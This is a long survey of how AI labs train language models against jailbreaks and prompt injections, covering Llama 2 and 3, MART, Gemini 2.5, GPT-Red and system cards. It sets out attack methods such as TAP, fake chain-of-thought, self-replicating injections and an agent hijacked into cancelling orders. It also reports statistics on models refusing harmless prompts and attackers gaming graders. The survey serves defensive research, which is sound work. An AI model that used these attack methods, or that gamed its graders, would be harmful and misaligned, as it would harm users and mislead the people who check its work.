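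Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harm labels. Part of that advantage may come from a change in instructions. The workers who compared the models were told to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The workers who produced the older labels had no such instruction, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues think they had probably rewarded evasiveness. The new method could also lead to over-optimisation, in which models trained for too long scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their responses to attacks.

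### Llama 2 and repeated rounds

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes red-teaming as a cycle that ran for several months. More than 350 people took part, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. After each exercise, Meta analysed the conversations and used them to fine-tune the model and train reward models. The red-teamers then attacked the next version. They noticed, for example, that some early versions would call a request inappropriate and then fulfil it.

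Paid annotators wrote further attack prompts, each combining a type of harm with a style of attack. At first they also wrote a safe response to each prompt. Meta stopped collecting these demonstrations after a few thousand, because the model had begun to write safe responses more detailed than the average annotator's. From then on, annotators wrote an attack prompt and chose the safer of two model responses to it.

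Meta also used context distillation, an easy way to get good responses from the model itself. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an attack, collected the safer response, and trained the model to give that response without the instruction. The method made some responses vaguer, so Meta kept the new response only when the safety reward model scored it above the original.

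To deal with the tension that Anthropic had found, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Reinforcement learning still needs one number, so Meta switched between the two scores instead of adding them. With $x$ as the prompt and $y$ as the response, the reward before rescaling was

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_{\text{safe}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a safety prompt or } r_{\text{safe}}(x,y)<0.15\\[2pt] r_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

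An answer to an ordinary question that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety receives a reward of 0.9. If its safety score were 0.1, its reward would be 0.1, however helpful it was. On a prompt that Meta had marked as a safety prompt, helpfulness does not count, so a bare refusal can receive the same reward as a safe completion if the safety model gives both the same score.

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" measures progress by the number of successful attacks a red-teamer could write per hour. For the model with 7 billion parameters, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Each new version also resisted, on average, 90% of the attacks that had worked in earlier exercises. The hourly rate is more informative because it reflects new attacks on the new model. But it depends on who is attacking and how hard they try, so a lab with different red-teamers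 could not compare its rate directly.

### MART: an attacker that learns between rounds

People still wrote the attacks for Llama 2. In *MART*, a Meta paper from later in 2023, Ge, Zhou and colleagues automated both the attack and the defence. They started with about 2,400 hand-written attack prompts, used roughly 1,700 for training and kept the rest for testing. The attacker and defender both began as 65-billion-parameter LLaMA models with ordinary instruction training.

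In each round, the attacker received prompts that had worked before and wrote similar ones. The defender answered them, and Meta's two reward models scored the answers. If an answer scored low for safety, its prompt became training data for the attacker. If an answer scored high for both safety and helpfulness, the prompt and answer became a demonstration for the defender. The defender never trained on its bad answers, so the method used only the first of the four routes.

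The helpfulness threshold kept bare refusals out of the training data. One test prompt asked what people who wanted to skip taxes might ask their accountant. The model replied that skipping taxes is illegal and listed questions about legal ways to save. That answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, and passed. A curt refusal of another prompt also scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, and failed.

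After four rounds, the share of responses to the test prompts that the safety reward model scored as unsafe had fallen from 31.4% to 4.8%. The share that human raters judged unsafe fell less, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The same reward model had selected the training data, so the defender may have learned to raise its scores in ways that people did not notice or value. On a set of Anthropic's red-teaming prompts not used in training, the share that human raters judged unsafe fell from 12.1% to 4.9%.

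Helpfulness scores on ordinary prompts dropped by 3% to 4% between the first round and the fourth. Ge and colleagues did not test the model on harmless prompts that look dangerous, where over-refusal would be most likely.

The attacker's success rate against the current defender was about 30% in the first round, 32% in the second, 20% in the third and 10% in the fourth. By then there were too few successes to train on, so the researchers stopped. They suggested bringing in people or other kinds of attack to go further. The attacker had learned only to write variations on prompts that had already worked, so other attacks might still have succeeded.

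### Llama 3: attacks in DPO

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta post-trained its flagship model in six rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Both stages included safety data, with attacks from people and from models. The DPO data contained preference pairs built from attacks, along with harmless borderline prompts.

Meta reports that the pairs worked especially well when the two responses had little in common, so that their embeddings were nearly orthogonal. This agrees with Razin and colleagues, who found that pairs of similar responses can make DPO reduce refusals. By that standard, Llama 2's safety comparisons would have been risky for DPO, because both responses were safe in 47% of them and only 18% paired a safe response with an unsafe one. A reward model can learn from pairs of similar responses without directly lowering the probability of a good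 response.

The right mix of attacks, borderline prompts and ordinary requests depended on the size of the model, so Meta adjusted it for each size. It judged each mix by both the violation rate and the false refusal rate, its term for over-refusal.

The paper's figures for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens prompts and responses, show how closely violations and false refusals are linked. In English, adding the filter to the largest Llama 3 model cut violations by 86% and raised false refusals by 102%. In French, it cut violations by 59% and raised false refusals by 29%. These are relative changes, so a rise from 1% to 2% and one from 20% to 40% would both count as 100%. The figures also measure the effect of adding a filter, so they are not evidence of what the training achieved.

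### OpenAI's move to graded reinforcement learning

Meta's papers concentrate on jailbreaks and harmful requests, while *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, deals mainly with prompt injection. The researchers had models generate conversations in which instructions of different rank agreed or conflicted. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The restaurant agent, for example, would be trained to summarise the reviews without mentioning penguins.

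OpenAI used the data to train GPT-3.5 Turbo by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The trained model resisted injections much better. It also resisted jailbreaks better, although the researchers had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. However, it began refusing some harmless prompts that the researchers had built to look like attacks.

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety training of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models. First, a model received a prompt and the written safety policy, and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model, also given the policy, selected the good examples. OpenAI then trained the reasoning model on these examples without showing it the policy, which taught it to recall the policy on its own. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the judge, again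 given the policy, scored the model's answers to further prompts.

No person wrote or compared responses. The judge saw only the final answer during reinforcement learning, because the researchers did not want to reward the model for reasoning that merely looked good. The resulting models resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests, but they differed from it in much more than their safety training.

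*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a new way of rewarding responses in training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. That works badly for questions with both innocent and dangerous uses, where a general answer is fine but a detailed one is not. The new reward multiplies a score for the response's safety by a score for its helpfulness, regardless of the category of the request. A dangerous answer receives a reward of zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal receives little if a safe and useful answer was possible.

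This is the same product that He and colleagues later used for injections, except that the scores here are graded rather than 0 or 1. Moving from pairs to graded rewards also made new attacks easier to use, because a lab that generates them automatically, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, can train on them directly with reinforcement learning.

### Google's defence of Gemini

The most detailed of these papers on attacks against agents is Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which studies an assistant that can read and send e-mail. In the main scenario, a user has mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation and now asks for a summary of the latest e-mail. The e-mail contains an injection, which succeeds only if Gemini calls the function that sends the number to the attacker. The attacker does not know the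 number or the conversation, so the same injection has to work for many users.

Google automated the search for such injections in three ways:

- In the actor-critic attack, one model proposes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to comply.
- Beam search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make compliance more likely.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) explores many rewordings at once and drops the least promising.

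In every scenario, at least one of the three attack methods found an injection that worked in more than 70% of test conversations with a version of Gemini 2.0 that had no defences. A highly successful attack cost less than $10.

Each of these searches yields only a handful of successful injections, too few for training. Google therefore showed the results to another model and asked it to adapt them to new situations. This produced many thousands of successful injections in varied styles, which Google placed in synthetic conversations involving many different tools.

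Google produced the good responses with a method much like Meta's context distillation. It added a warning after the retrieved text against revealing private information, and collected the responses in which the attack failed. A separate model, which did not see the untrusted text, then checked whether each response did what the user had asked. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on the responses that passed.

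It also applied reinforcement learning, but the account of the training mentions this in only one sentence, which notes that this method needs no reference responses. The account does not specify the reward, how many attacks went into this stage, or how much each of the two methods contributed.

Google first tested Gemini 2.5 on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing injections it had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools absent from the fine-tuning data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then reran their three searches directly against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of the best injection each search found when the target was a passport number.

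| Tool | Search | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail, included in fine-tuning | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, left out of fine-tuning | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average over the six rows fell from 89% to 42%. Random tokens almost stopped working, while attacks in natural language remained effective. An attacker can choose the best method, so the 94.6% matters more than the average. Shi and colleagues say that the static test alone would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness.

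Two tools are too few to show whether the training carried over to the unfamiliar calendar tool. TAP's results are consistent with a failure to carry over, but the actor-critic attack's success fell more on the calendar than on e-mail.

The warning also helped outside training. When Google added it to the prompts of Gemini 2.0, TAP's success rate on the calendar fell to 10.8%, compared with 94.6% against the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 without a warning. Combining the warning with the fine-tuned model lowered the rate to 6.2%. However, the warning tells the model to keep private information private, which would hinder a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues conclude that training should be one of several layers of defence.

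As evidence that Gemini 2.5 remained useful, the paper notes that the model matched other top models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots. The leaderboard does not test whether an agent abandons legitimate tasks because a page happens to contain a command.

### Comparisons with and without the attacks

These papers show that four major labs trained models on attacks, and describe the methods in enough detail for others to try them. The effect of the attack data is harder to determine, because that requires comparing the model with a version trained without it.

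The Gemini paper has no such version. Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in far more than its training on injections. Shi and colleagues think that 2.5's greater capability probably made natural-language attacks harder to suppress, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's. If so, the training had a larger effect than the table shows, but the effect was smaller if 2.5 would have been more robust even without that training.

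Anthropic trained some models only on helpfulness data, without the red-teaming attacks. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that these models were far easier to red-team than models trained on both kinds of data. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tested both types during reinforcement learning with 64 attack prompts that were not in the training data. The helpfulness-only model became more harmful as training went on, while the model trained on both became less harmful. Preference optimisation for helpfulness can thus make a model easier to misuse, and red-teaming data can reverse that effect.

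*Llama 2* contains the most systematic comparison of different amounts of safety data. Meta held the helpfulness data constant at about 900,000 examples and trained six versions with between 0% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose markedly as the share of safety examples grew, and average helpfulness scores stayed level. Both sets of scores came from Meta's own reward models.

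Over-refusal rose too as Meta added safety data, but hardly at all on ordinary prompts, where even the version trained on all the data refused only about 0.05%. On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas crack, the false refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%. Meta also told the model to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza an abomination, then invited her out for a slice. The version trained on half the safety data accepted and complained about pineapple, while the version trained on all of it declined and objected to the word "abomination".

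*The Instruction Hierarchy* also has a proper baseline, a GPT-3.5 Turbo that received the same general training without the examples of conflicting instructions, so those examples probably caused the improvement. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* includes controlled experiments too, but they compare two ways of rewarding responses and provide little evidence about the value of the attacks.

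Most of these comparisons remove all the safety data at once, so they show only that a model needs some training on harmful requests. Plain requests that nobody crafted as attacks might provide much of the same benefit. MART comes closer to testing the attacks themselves, because Ge and colleagues changed the attacker and kept the rest of the method the same. When the attacker only saw examples and did not train between rounds, its attacks succeeded least often and the defender improved least.

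Attacks with a high success rate did not always make useful training data. Ge and colleagues also tried a method that adds computer-optimised strings of odd text to harmful requests. It was the most successful attack in the first round, but its success rate fell as soon as the defender had trained on it. The strings always came at the end of the request and did not resemble human writing, so the defender could easily learn to recognise them. Learning this did little to protect it against attacks in ordinary language, and its results on the hand-written test prompts were mediocre.

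## GPT-Red: one industrial training run in detail

MART's attacker could only write variations on prompts that had already worked. GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in a paper and a blog post in July 2026, can test a draft on the defender and revise it based on the result before submitting it. OpenAI also gave GPT-Red far more training, in what Wallace and colleagues call the largest documented safety training run on a language model.

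OpenAI carried out two separate training runs. In the first, it trained GPT-Red against a group of defender models. In the second, it trained the production model GPT-5.6 partly on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. GPT-Red's success rate against other models is a result of the first run, and GPT-5.6's resistance to attacks is a result of the second.

### The self-play loop

Take the agent that summarises restaurant reviews. One pass through the loop would go like this:

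1. The training program picks the task, one of the defenders and an insertion point, which is the one place where GPT-Red may write. Here it could be the text of a single review page. The program also sets a goal, such as getting the agent to send private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender, revising it as often as its budget of queries and time allows.
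3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Programs and judge models check that it obeys the rules, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The program puts the attack on the page and lets the defender carry on from that point.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the summary.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

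To test a draft, GPT-Red saves it as a file and calls a tool that runs the defender on it. The tool can return the defender's actions, the verdicts of judge models and the probability that the defender assigned to each token. If a draft fails but makes the forbidden action ten times as likely as the previous draft did, these probabilities indicate which way to revise it.

GPT-Red can also write code that tests many drafts at once. In one task, the defender had to name the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a script that tried several versions of the same trick five times each, and at least four versions fooled the defender every time. In another task, it found a secret PIN by narrowing down the possibilities over a series of queries.

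Wallace and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from revising its attacks. They used a frozen internal model, trained only to be helpful, to attack a GPT-5-series model on IH-Challenge, OpenAI's dataset of conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked instructions. For the same number of queries, the attacker broke the defender in more cases when it could use earlier results to revise its attacks than when it made independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

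The validity rules limit GPT-Red to roughly what a real attacker could do. It may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the tool itself or the file where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. However, GPT-Red can see the target model's token probabilities and full record of actions, which most real attackers would rarely see for a deployed model.

Some questionable successes still pass the checks. One direct-injection task banned Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the reply as a violation. Another task required valid JSON, and the attacker asked for so many nested levels that the defender was likely to lose track of the brackets. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like the first. A defender trained on such attacks may learn more about the grader's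 quirks than about whose instructions to follow.

### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

Summarising reviews is an ordinary capability task that a lab could use to train an agent without any attack. To turn such a task into an attack environment, OpenAI pauses the agent when it calls a tool, lets GPT-Red edit part of what the tool returns, and resumes the agent. OpenAI can do this with the tasks it already uses in post-training, including those for GPT-5.6, so the attack environments cover much of the work that the production model is learning to do. If a task has its own grader, that grader can also supply part of the defender's reward, because it can still check whether the agent did the job.

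| Setting | What GPT-Red may change |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | The text of one website |
| E-mail and calendar | One message or event description |
| Functions defined by a developer | The output of one function |
| Coding | Selected local files, or the output of one tool |
| Operating a computer from screenshots | One region of a page, such as an advertisement |
| Search results and documents | One image |
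| Direct injection | One lower-ranked message in a chat |
| Jailbreak | The user's side of the conversation |

For the image attacks, GPT-Red can use an image generator and must submit only a picture. If the picture replaces a document, it has to preserve the facts the agent needs, because otherwise the agent would fail its task whether or not it resisted the attack.

Direct injections are easier to grade because the higher-ranked message contains rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. GPT-Red tries to make the defender break one of these rules. When one side succeeds, the other usually fails, so the rewards are often symmetric.

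For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise this score, and the defender lowers it by refusing or giving a safe completion. OpenAI rejects attacks that contain the forbidden content along with a request to translate it, because the answer would give the user nothing materially new. It also rejects attacks that do not look like a plausible conversation.

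### Why GPT-Red faced several defenders

When OpenAI first tried self-play with a single defender, the attacker often narrowed to a few strategies, the same mode collapse that Perez and colleagues had seen in 2022. The researchers found that adding defenders could counter this, especially if the defenders were robust to different kinds of attack. An attack that works on one defender may fail on another, so the attacker does better if it first probes each one for weaknesses.

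To check that this happened, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found against each defender on the other eight. Many worked, but some did not, which suggests that GPT-Red had adapted those to particular models.

Training the defenders at the same time also helped. In a smaller self-play run, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker had not forgotten how to exploit old weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against fixed defenders. These attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained on, and were more prone to mode collapse. The paper gives no detailed results for this comparison.

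### Scale and precursors

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its opponents included past production models up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI mixed some of its standard reinforcement-learning tasks into the training so that GPT-Red would stay good at following instructions and using coding tools. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series.

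That comparison gives only a relative scale, because OpenAI has not published the compute used for those production models. It has published a figure for a different project, an automated search for universal jailbreaks. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI reported that the search used more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics chip or the equivalent, which would take one chip about 80 years.

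OpenAI trained several precursors to GPT-Red over the preceding six months, using increasing amounts of compute. An automated attacker had also found a new class of injections against the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and OpenAI responded with an adversarially trained model and stronger safeguards around it.

OpenAI's two accounts differ on which production model was the first to be trained on the precursors' attacks. Wallace and colleagues name GPT-5.2 in the paper, but OpenAI names GPT-5.3 in the blog post. GPT-5.2 is therefore an uncertain baseline for comparing versions, since it may already have had this training. GPT-5.1 is a safer baseline because it came before both models.

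### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6 and included them as tasks in that model's reinforcement learning, alongside tasks that taught other skills. GPT-5.6 responded to each page or message containing an injection, and training reinforced the responses that handled the attack properly. This required no demonstrations or preference pairs.

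Attackers and defenders take turns improving across generations of models. GPT-5.5 was GPT-Red's starting point and an opponent in its training, GPT-Red's attacks were then used to train GPT-5.6, and a later attacker can train against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call this a flywheel for safety. GPT-5.6 was not a defender in the self-play run, and GPT-Red did not learn from GPT-5.6's improvements while that model trained.

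OpenAI measured how often each attack in a set succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. It also reserved one dataset from each area, such as web search, and every agentic coding task for testing. This makes the test demanding, but it also means that GPT-5.6 did not train on the strongest attacks in the set or on injections in agentic coding, where a hijacked agent can do serious damage.

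### How well GPT-Red attacks

For the best-known result, OpenAI used an internal copy of the scenarios from a public competition in which people had tried to hijack AI agents with indirect prompt injections. OpenAI removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's blog post reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

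A substantial part of the 71-percentage-point gap comes from being able to query the defender rather than from GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues call that gain significant but give no figure in the text, so the exact share due to query access is hard to state. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 for the same number of queries, and it also tended to make more of them.

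In a second comparison, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 had the same tools, and each tried to make a coding agent based on the small model GPT-5.4 mini leak data in ten new scenarios. They could choose which scenario to attack and use what they had learned in earlier ones. Over three runs each, both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. This is better evidence for the value of the training than the comparison with humans, though ten scenarios is a small sample.

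OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a live agent that ran a vending machine in its office. Andon Labs, which built the agent, had given it control of prices and orders. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent with a message that posed as coming from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Few outside attackers would have a simulation that matched the real system so closely.

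Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review that the model was "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2026). That description fits the tests, which gave GPT-Red a goal and a place to write. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 produced very different figures, depending on how it chose the attacks.

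| Attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the competition scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks from datasets and areas left out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
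| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Resisted 100%, after OpenAI discounted one grading error |

The first two rows are averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including many that were probably weak. The sets in the third row contain attacks that OpenAI had selected for their strength, or tasks unlike those in training. Results on these sets show that some of what GPT-5.6 learned carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but up to about half of the attacks in a difficult set still worked. Some of these failures come from mislabelled and ambiguous cases, which can prevent any model from reaching 100%.

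OpenAI tested the model without the other safeguards used in its products, so the success rates in the competition scenarios are higher than a real attacker would achieve. But GPT-Red wrote most of the attacks for both training and testing, and attacks by the same author may share a style even when the tasks differ. The human attacks avoid this problem, but they were a fixed set from the year before. The tests of Gemini 2.5 showed how much such a set can overstate a model's robustness.

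The improvement against fake chain-of-thought attacks is the most striking. These attacks imitate the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so that the defender mistakes the planted text for its own earlier reasoning and acts on it. An early version of GPT-Red found the technique, which other researchers discovered independently at about the same time. In self-play, the technique tended to appear late in training, after the attacker had exhausted simpler tricks such as false system messages.

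The test attacks came from an attacker that specialised in this technique, which OpenAI had known about for some time before it finished GPT-5.6. The result therefore shows that training can repair a known weakness, but it is weaker evidence about undiscovered techniques. GPT-5.6 also improved on the five other direct-injection benchmarks that OpenAI reported, including TensorTrust, a collection of attacks from an online game in which people tried to get past a model's password protection.

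In August, OpenAI updated the system card with more precise figures for indirect injections against all three versions of the model, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks succeeded slightly more often against the most capable version, Sol (3.77% of attempts), than against the cheaper Terra (3.32%) or the fast version, Luna (2.94%).

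Older tests with fixed attacks had already become too easy for some uses. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Sol had scored a perfect 1.000 in June on injections through connected services such as e-mail, and 0.910 on those through function calls. OpenAI dropped both tests from its next major system card because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score.

### What OpenAI controlled, and what it did not

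Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller controlled experiment on self-play. They trained copies of a small GPT-5-series model as defenders on IH-Challenge tasks, each against a different attacker: a frozen model that wrote attacks without testing them, a frozen model that could query the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. They then tested the defenders on direct injections that had not appeared in training. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

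This supports OpenAI's decision to train its attacker. However, the experiment covers only direct injections, and its defender trains together with the attacker, whereas GPT-5.6 received attacks from a GPT-Red that had stopped learning. A learning attacker also takes more compute than a frozen one.

OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so comparisons with GPT-5.1 and other earlier models cannot separate the effect of those attacks from the effects of other changes between versions. General progress alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 5.2% to 95.9% against one technique, particularly as Shi and colleagues think that greater capability can make a model easier to hijack. GPT-Red's contribution to the smaller improvements is much less certain.

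Evidence on over-refusal is also missing. OpenAI says in the blog post that the training left normal capabilities unaffected, based on general tests and tasks designed to detect over-refusal. It concludes that GPT-5.6 resists malicious instructions better and has not simply become more reluctant to act. The post gives no figures for these tests, and the paper lists over-refusal among the things to measure but reports no result.

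OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the trend continued with Astra, a model released in September and trained with the same general approach. In GPT-Red's tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attempts and 99.79% of indirect ones, compared with 96.23% of indirect attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 attacks from its own 2026 competitions to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. The estimate was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Astra did better than Sol in both sets of results, but the two models also differ in many other respects.

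Such high resistance may slow the flywheel. Wallace and colleagues expect more robust models to give future attackers a better learning signal, since easy tricks no longer earn rewards. But an attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and it would rarely get one against a defender that resists 9,999 of 10,000 attempts. The next attacker would have to start out stronger, use its queries better or face harder scenarios.

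### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it deploys, so that outsiders cannot use the skills it was trained in. SiliconANGLE reported that the company will not release it. The published accounts also leave out much of what another lab would need to repeat the work or check the results:

- the full collection of attacks, beyond a selection of examples
- the attack environments, and the instructions for the judge models
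- the reinforcement-learning algorithm and the exact reward formulas
- the absolute amount of compute
- the number of attacks used to train GPT-5.6, and their share of its training
- the results of the over-refusal tests.

The paper explains the structure of the loop and the rules for attackers, and IH-Challenge gives outsiders a starting point for direct injections. But outsiders can't reproduce the production run from this information.

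### Limits on the kinds of attack

GPT-Red trained mainly on prompt injections in text. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and attacks through images. The figures for GPT-5.6 reflect this emphasis, so they provide little evidence of how the model handles a user who gradually steers a conversation towards forbidden content, or how it behaves as an agent when it reads a doctored photograph.

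OpenAI has since tested Astra on fixed jailbreak prompts written by GPT-Red and other attacker models. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI also ran tests in which attackers adjusted their strategy over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models in both kinds of test, but the fixed prompts were designed to break those earlier models, which put them at a disadvantage.

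The goals that researchers set are another limit. In September, OpenAI disclosed that it had found self-replicating prompt injections, which make an agent copy the injection into its own e-mails or files, where another agent might read it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulations, and its examples show a single agent copying an injection, not a chain of infected agents.

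*AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, quotes OpenAI's explanation that researchers had required the injection to reproduce itself, so the attacker did not arrive at this behaviour through its usual goals alone. A small attacker trained in the style of GPT-Red found the e-mail and file attacks, while an ordinary GPT-5.5 working in a coding tool found one that spread through Slack. OpenAI has now made self-replication one of the goals in GPT-Red's training, so that future models will encounter such attacks before release.

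## What system cards and disclosure surveys reveal

Few models come with a paper as detailed as the one on GPT-Red. For most, the main public record is the system card. These cards have grown long, with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 running to more than 200 pages. Much of it covers tests, including many attacks on the finished model, and far less of it covers training on attacks.

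### The Atlas browser agent

OpenAI's December 2025 blog post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* describes one full cycle of attack and retraining. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type for the user.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections against this agent. Like GPT-Red, the attacker could test and revise its drafts before submitting one. A simulator returned the agent's actions and its full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users.

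Reinforcement learning suited the job because the attacks OpenAI cared about, such as making the agent send an e-mail or move money, take many steps and succeed or fail only at the end. Some attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI also saw attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. In its demonstration, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds a planted e-mail in the inbox and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

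OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that the current version failed to resist, and released one of these versions to all Atlas users. OpenAI says such attacks also help improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. The post is direct evidence that model-written attacks helped train a consumer product.

OpenAI gives three reasons for training the attacker by reinforcement learning, but describes the agent's training only as adversarial training, a term that covers demonstrations, preference pairs and reinforcement learning. It doesn't report the number of attacks or their success rate before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer the new version was. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

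### The GPT-6 Astra card

The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra gives more information about the attackers but no more about the data. OpenAI writes that Astra continues to scale up the GPT-Red approach, and refers readers to the GPT-Red paper for the method. The card's general section on data and training mentions diverse datasets, the filtering of personal information and reinforcement learning for reasoning, but not attacks.

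OpenAI credits Astra's resistance to jailbreaks partly to "new robustness safety training techniques", most of which it does not describe. It does say that it trained Astra to be more conservative with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to refuse them a wider range of requests that have both harmless and dangerous uses. If this works, a lab can tighten refusals for a few people without increasing over-refusal for everyone else.

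The card is most informative about which attackers OpenAI kept out of training. They included the attacker behind half of the fixed jailbreak prompts and all the attackers in the multi-turn tests. OpenAI calls the multi-turn attackers "quite different" from those it used in training. Scoring in the multi-turn tests was also strict, since Astra passed only if it resisted all *n* of an attacker's attempts. A model with a 99% chance of resisting each independent attempt would resist 100 in a row only 37% of the time.

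OpenAI regards Astra's improvement on these tests as promising evidence that its robustness generalises. The improvement is the card's best sign that Astra learned more than how to resist the attacks it trained on. But OpenAI also changed the mix of pretraining data and how it graded reinforcement learning, and the card reports no results for a version of Astra trained without attacks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training on attacks.

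In a second part of the training, OpenAI works through many examples with the model to teach it the Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, and to identify and resist injections. The card does not separate the effect of this part from that of training against GPT-Red. Either could have helped in a test where an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board full of planted instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

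OpenAI reports that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones, based on requests that touch on sensitive or easily misread topics. This over-refusal result is useful evidence about jailbreak training, but not about training on injections.

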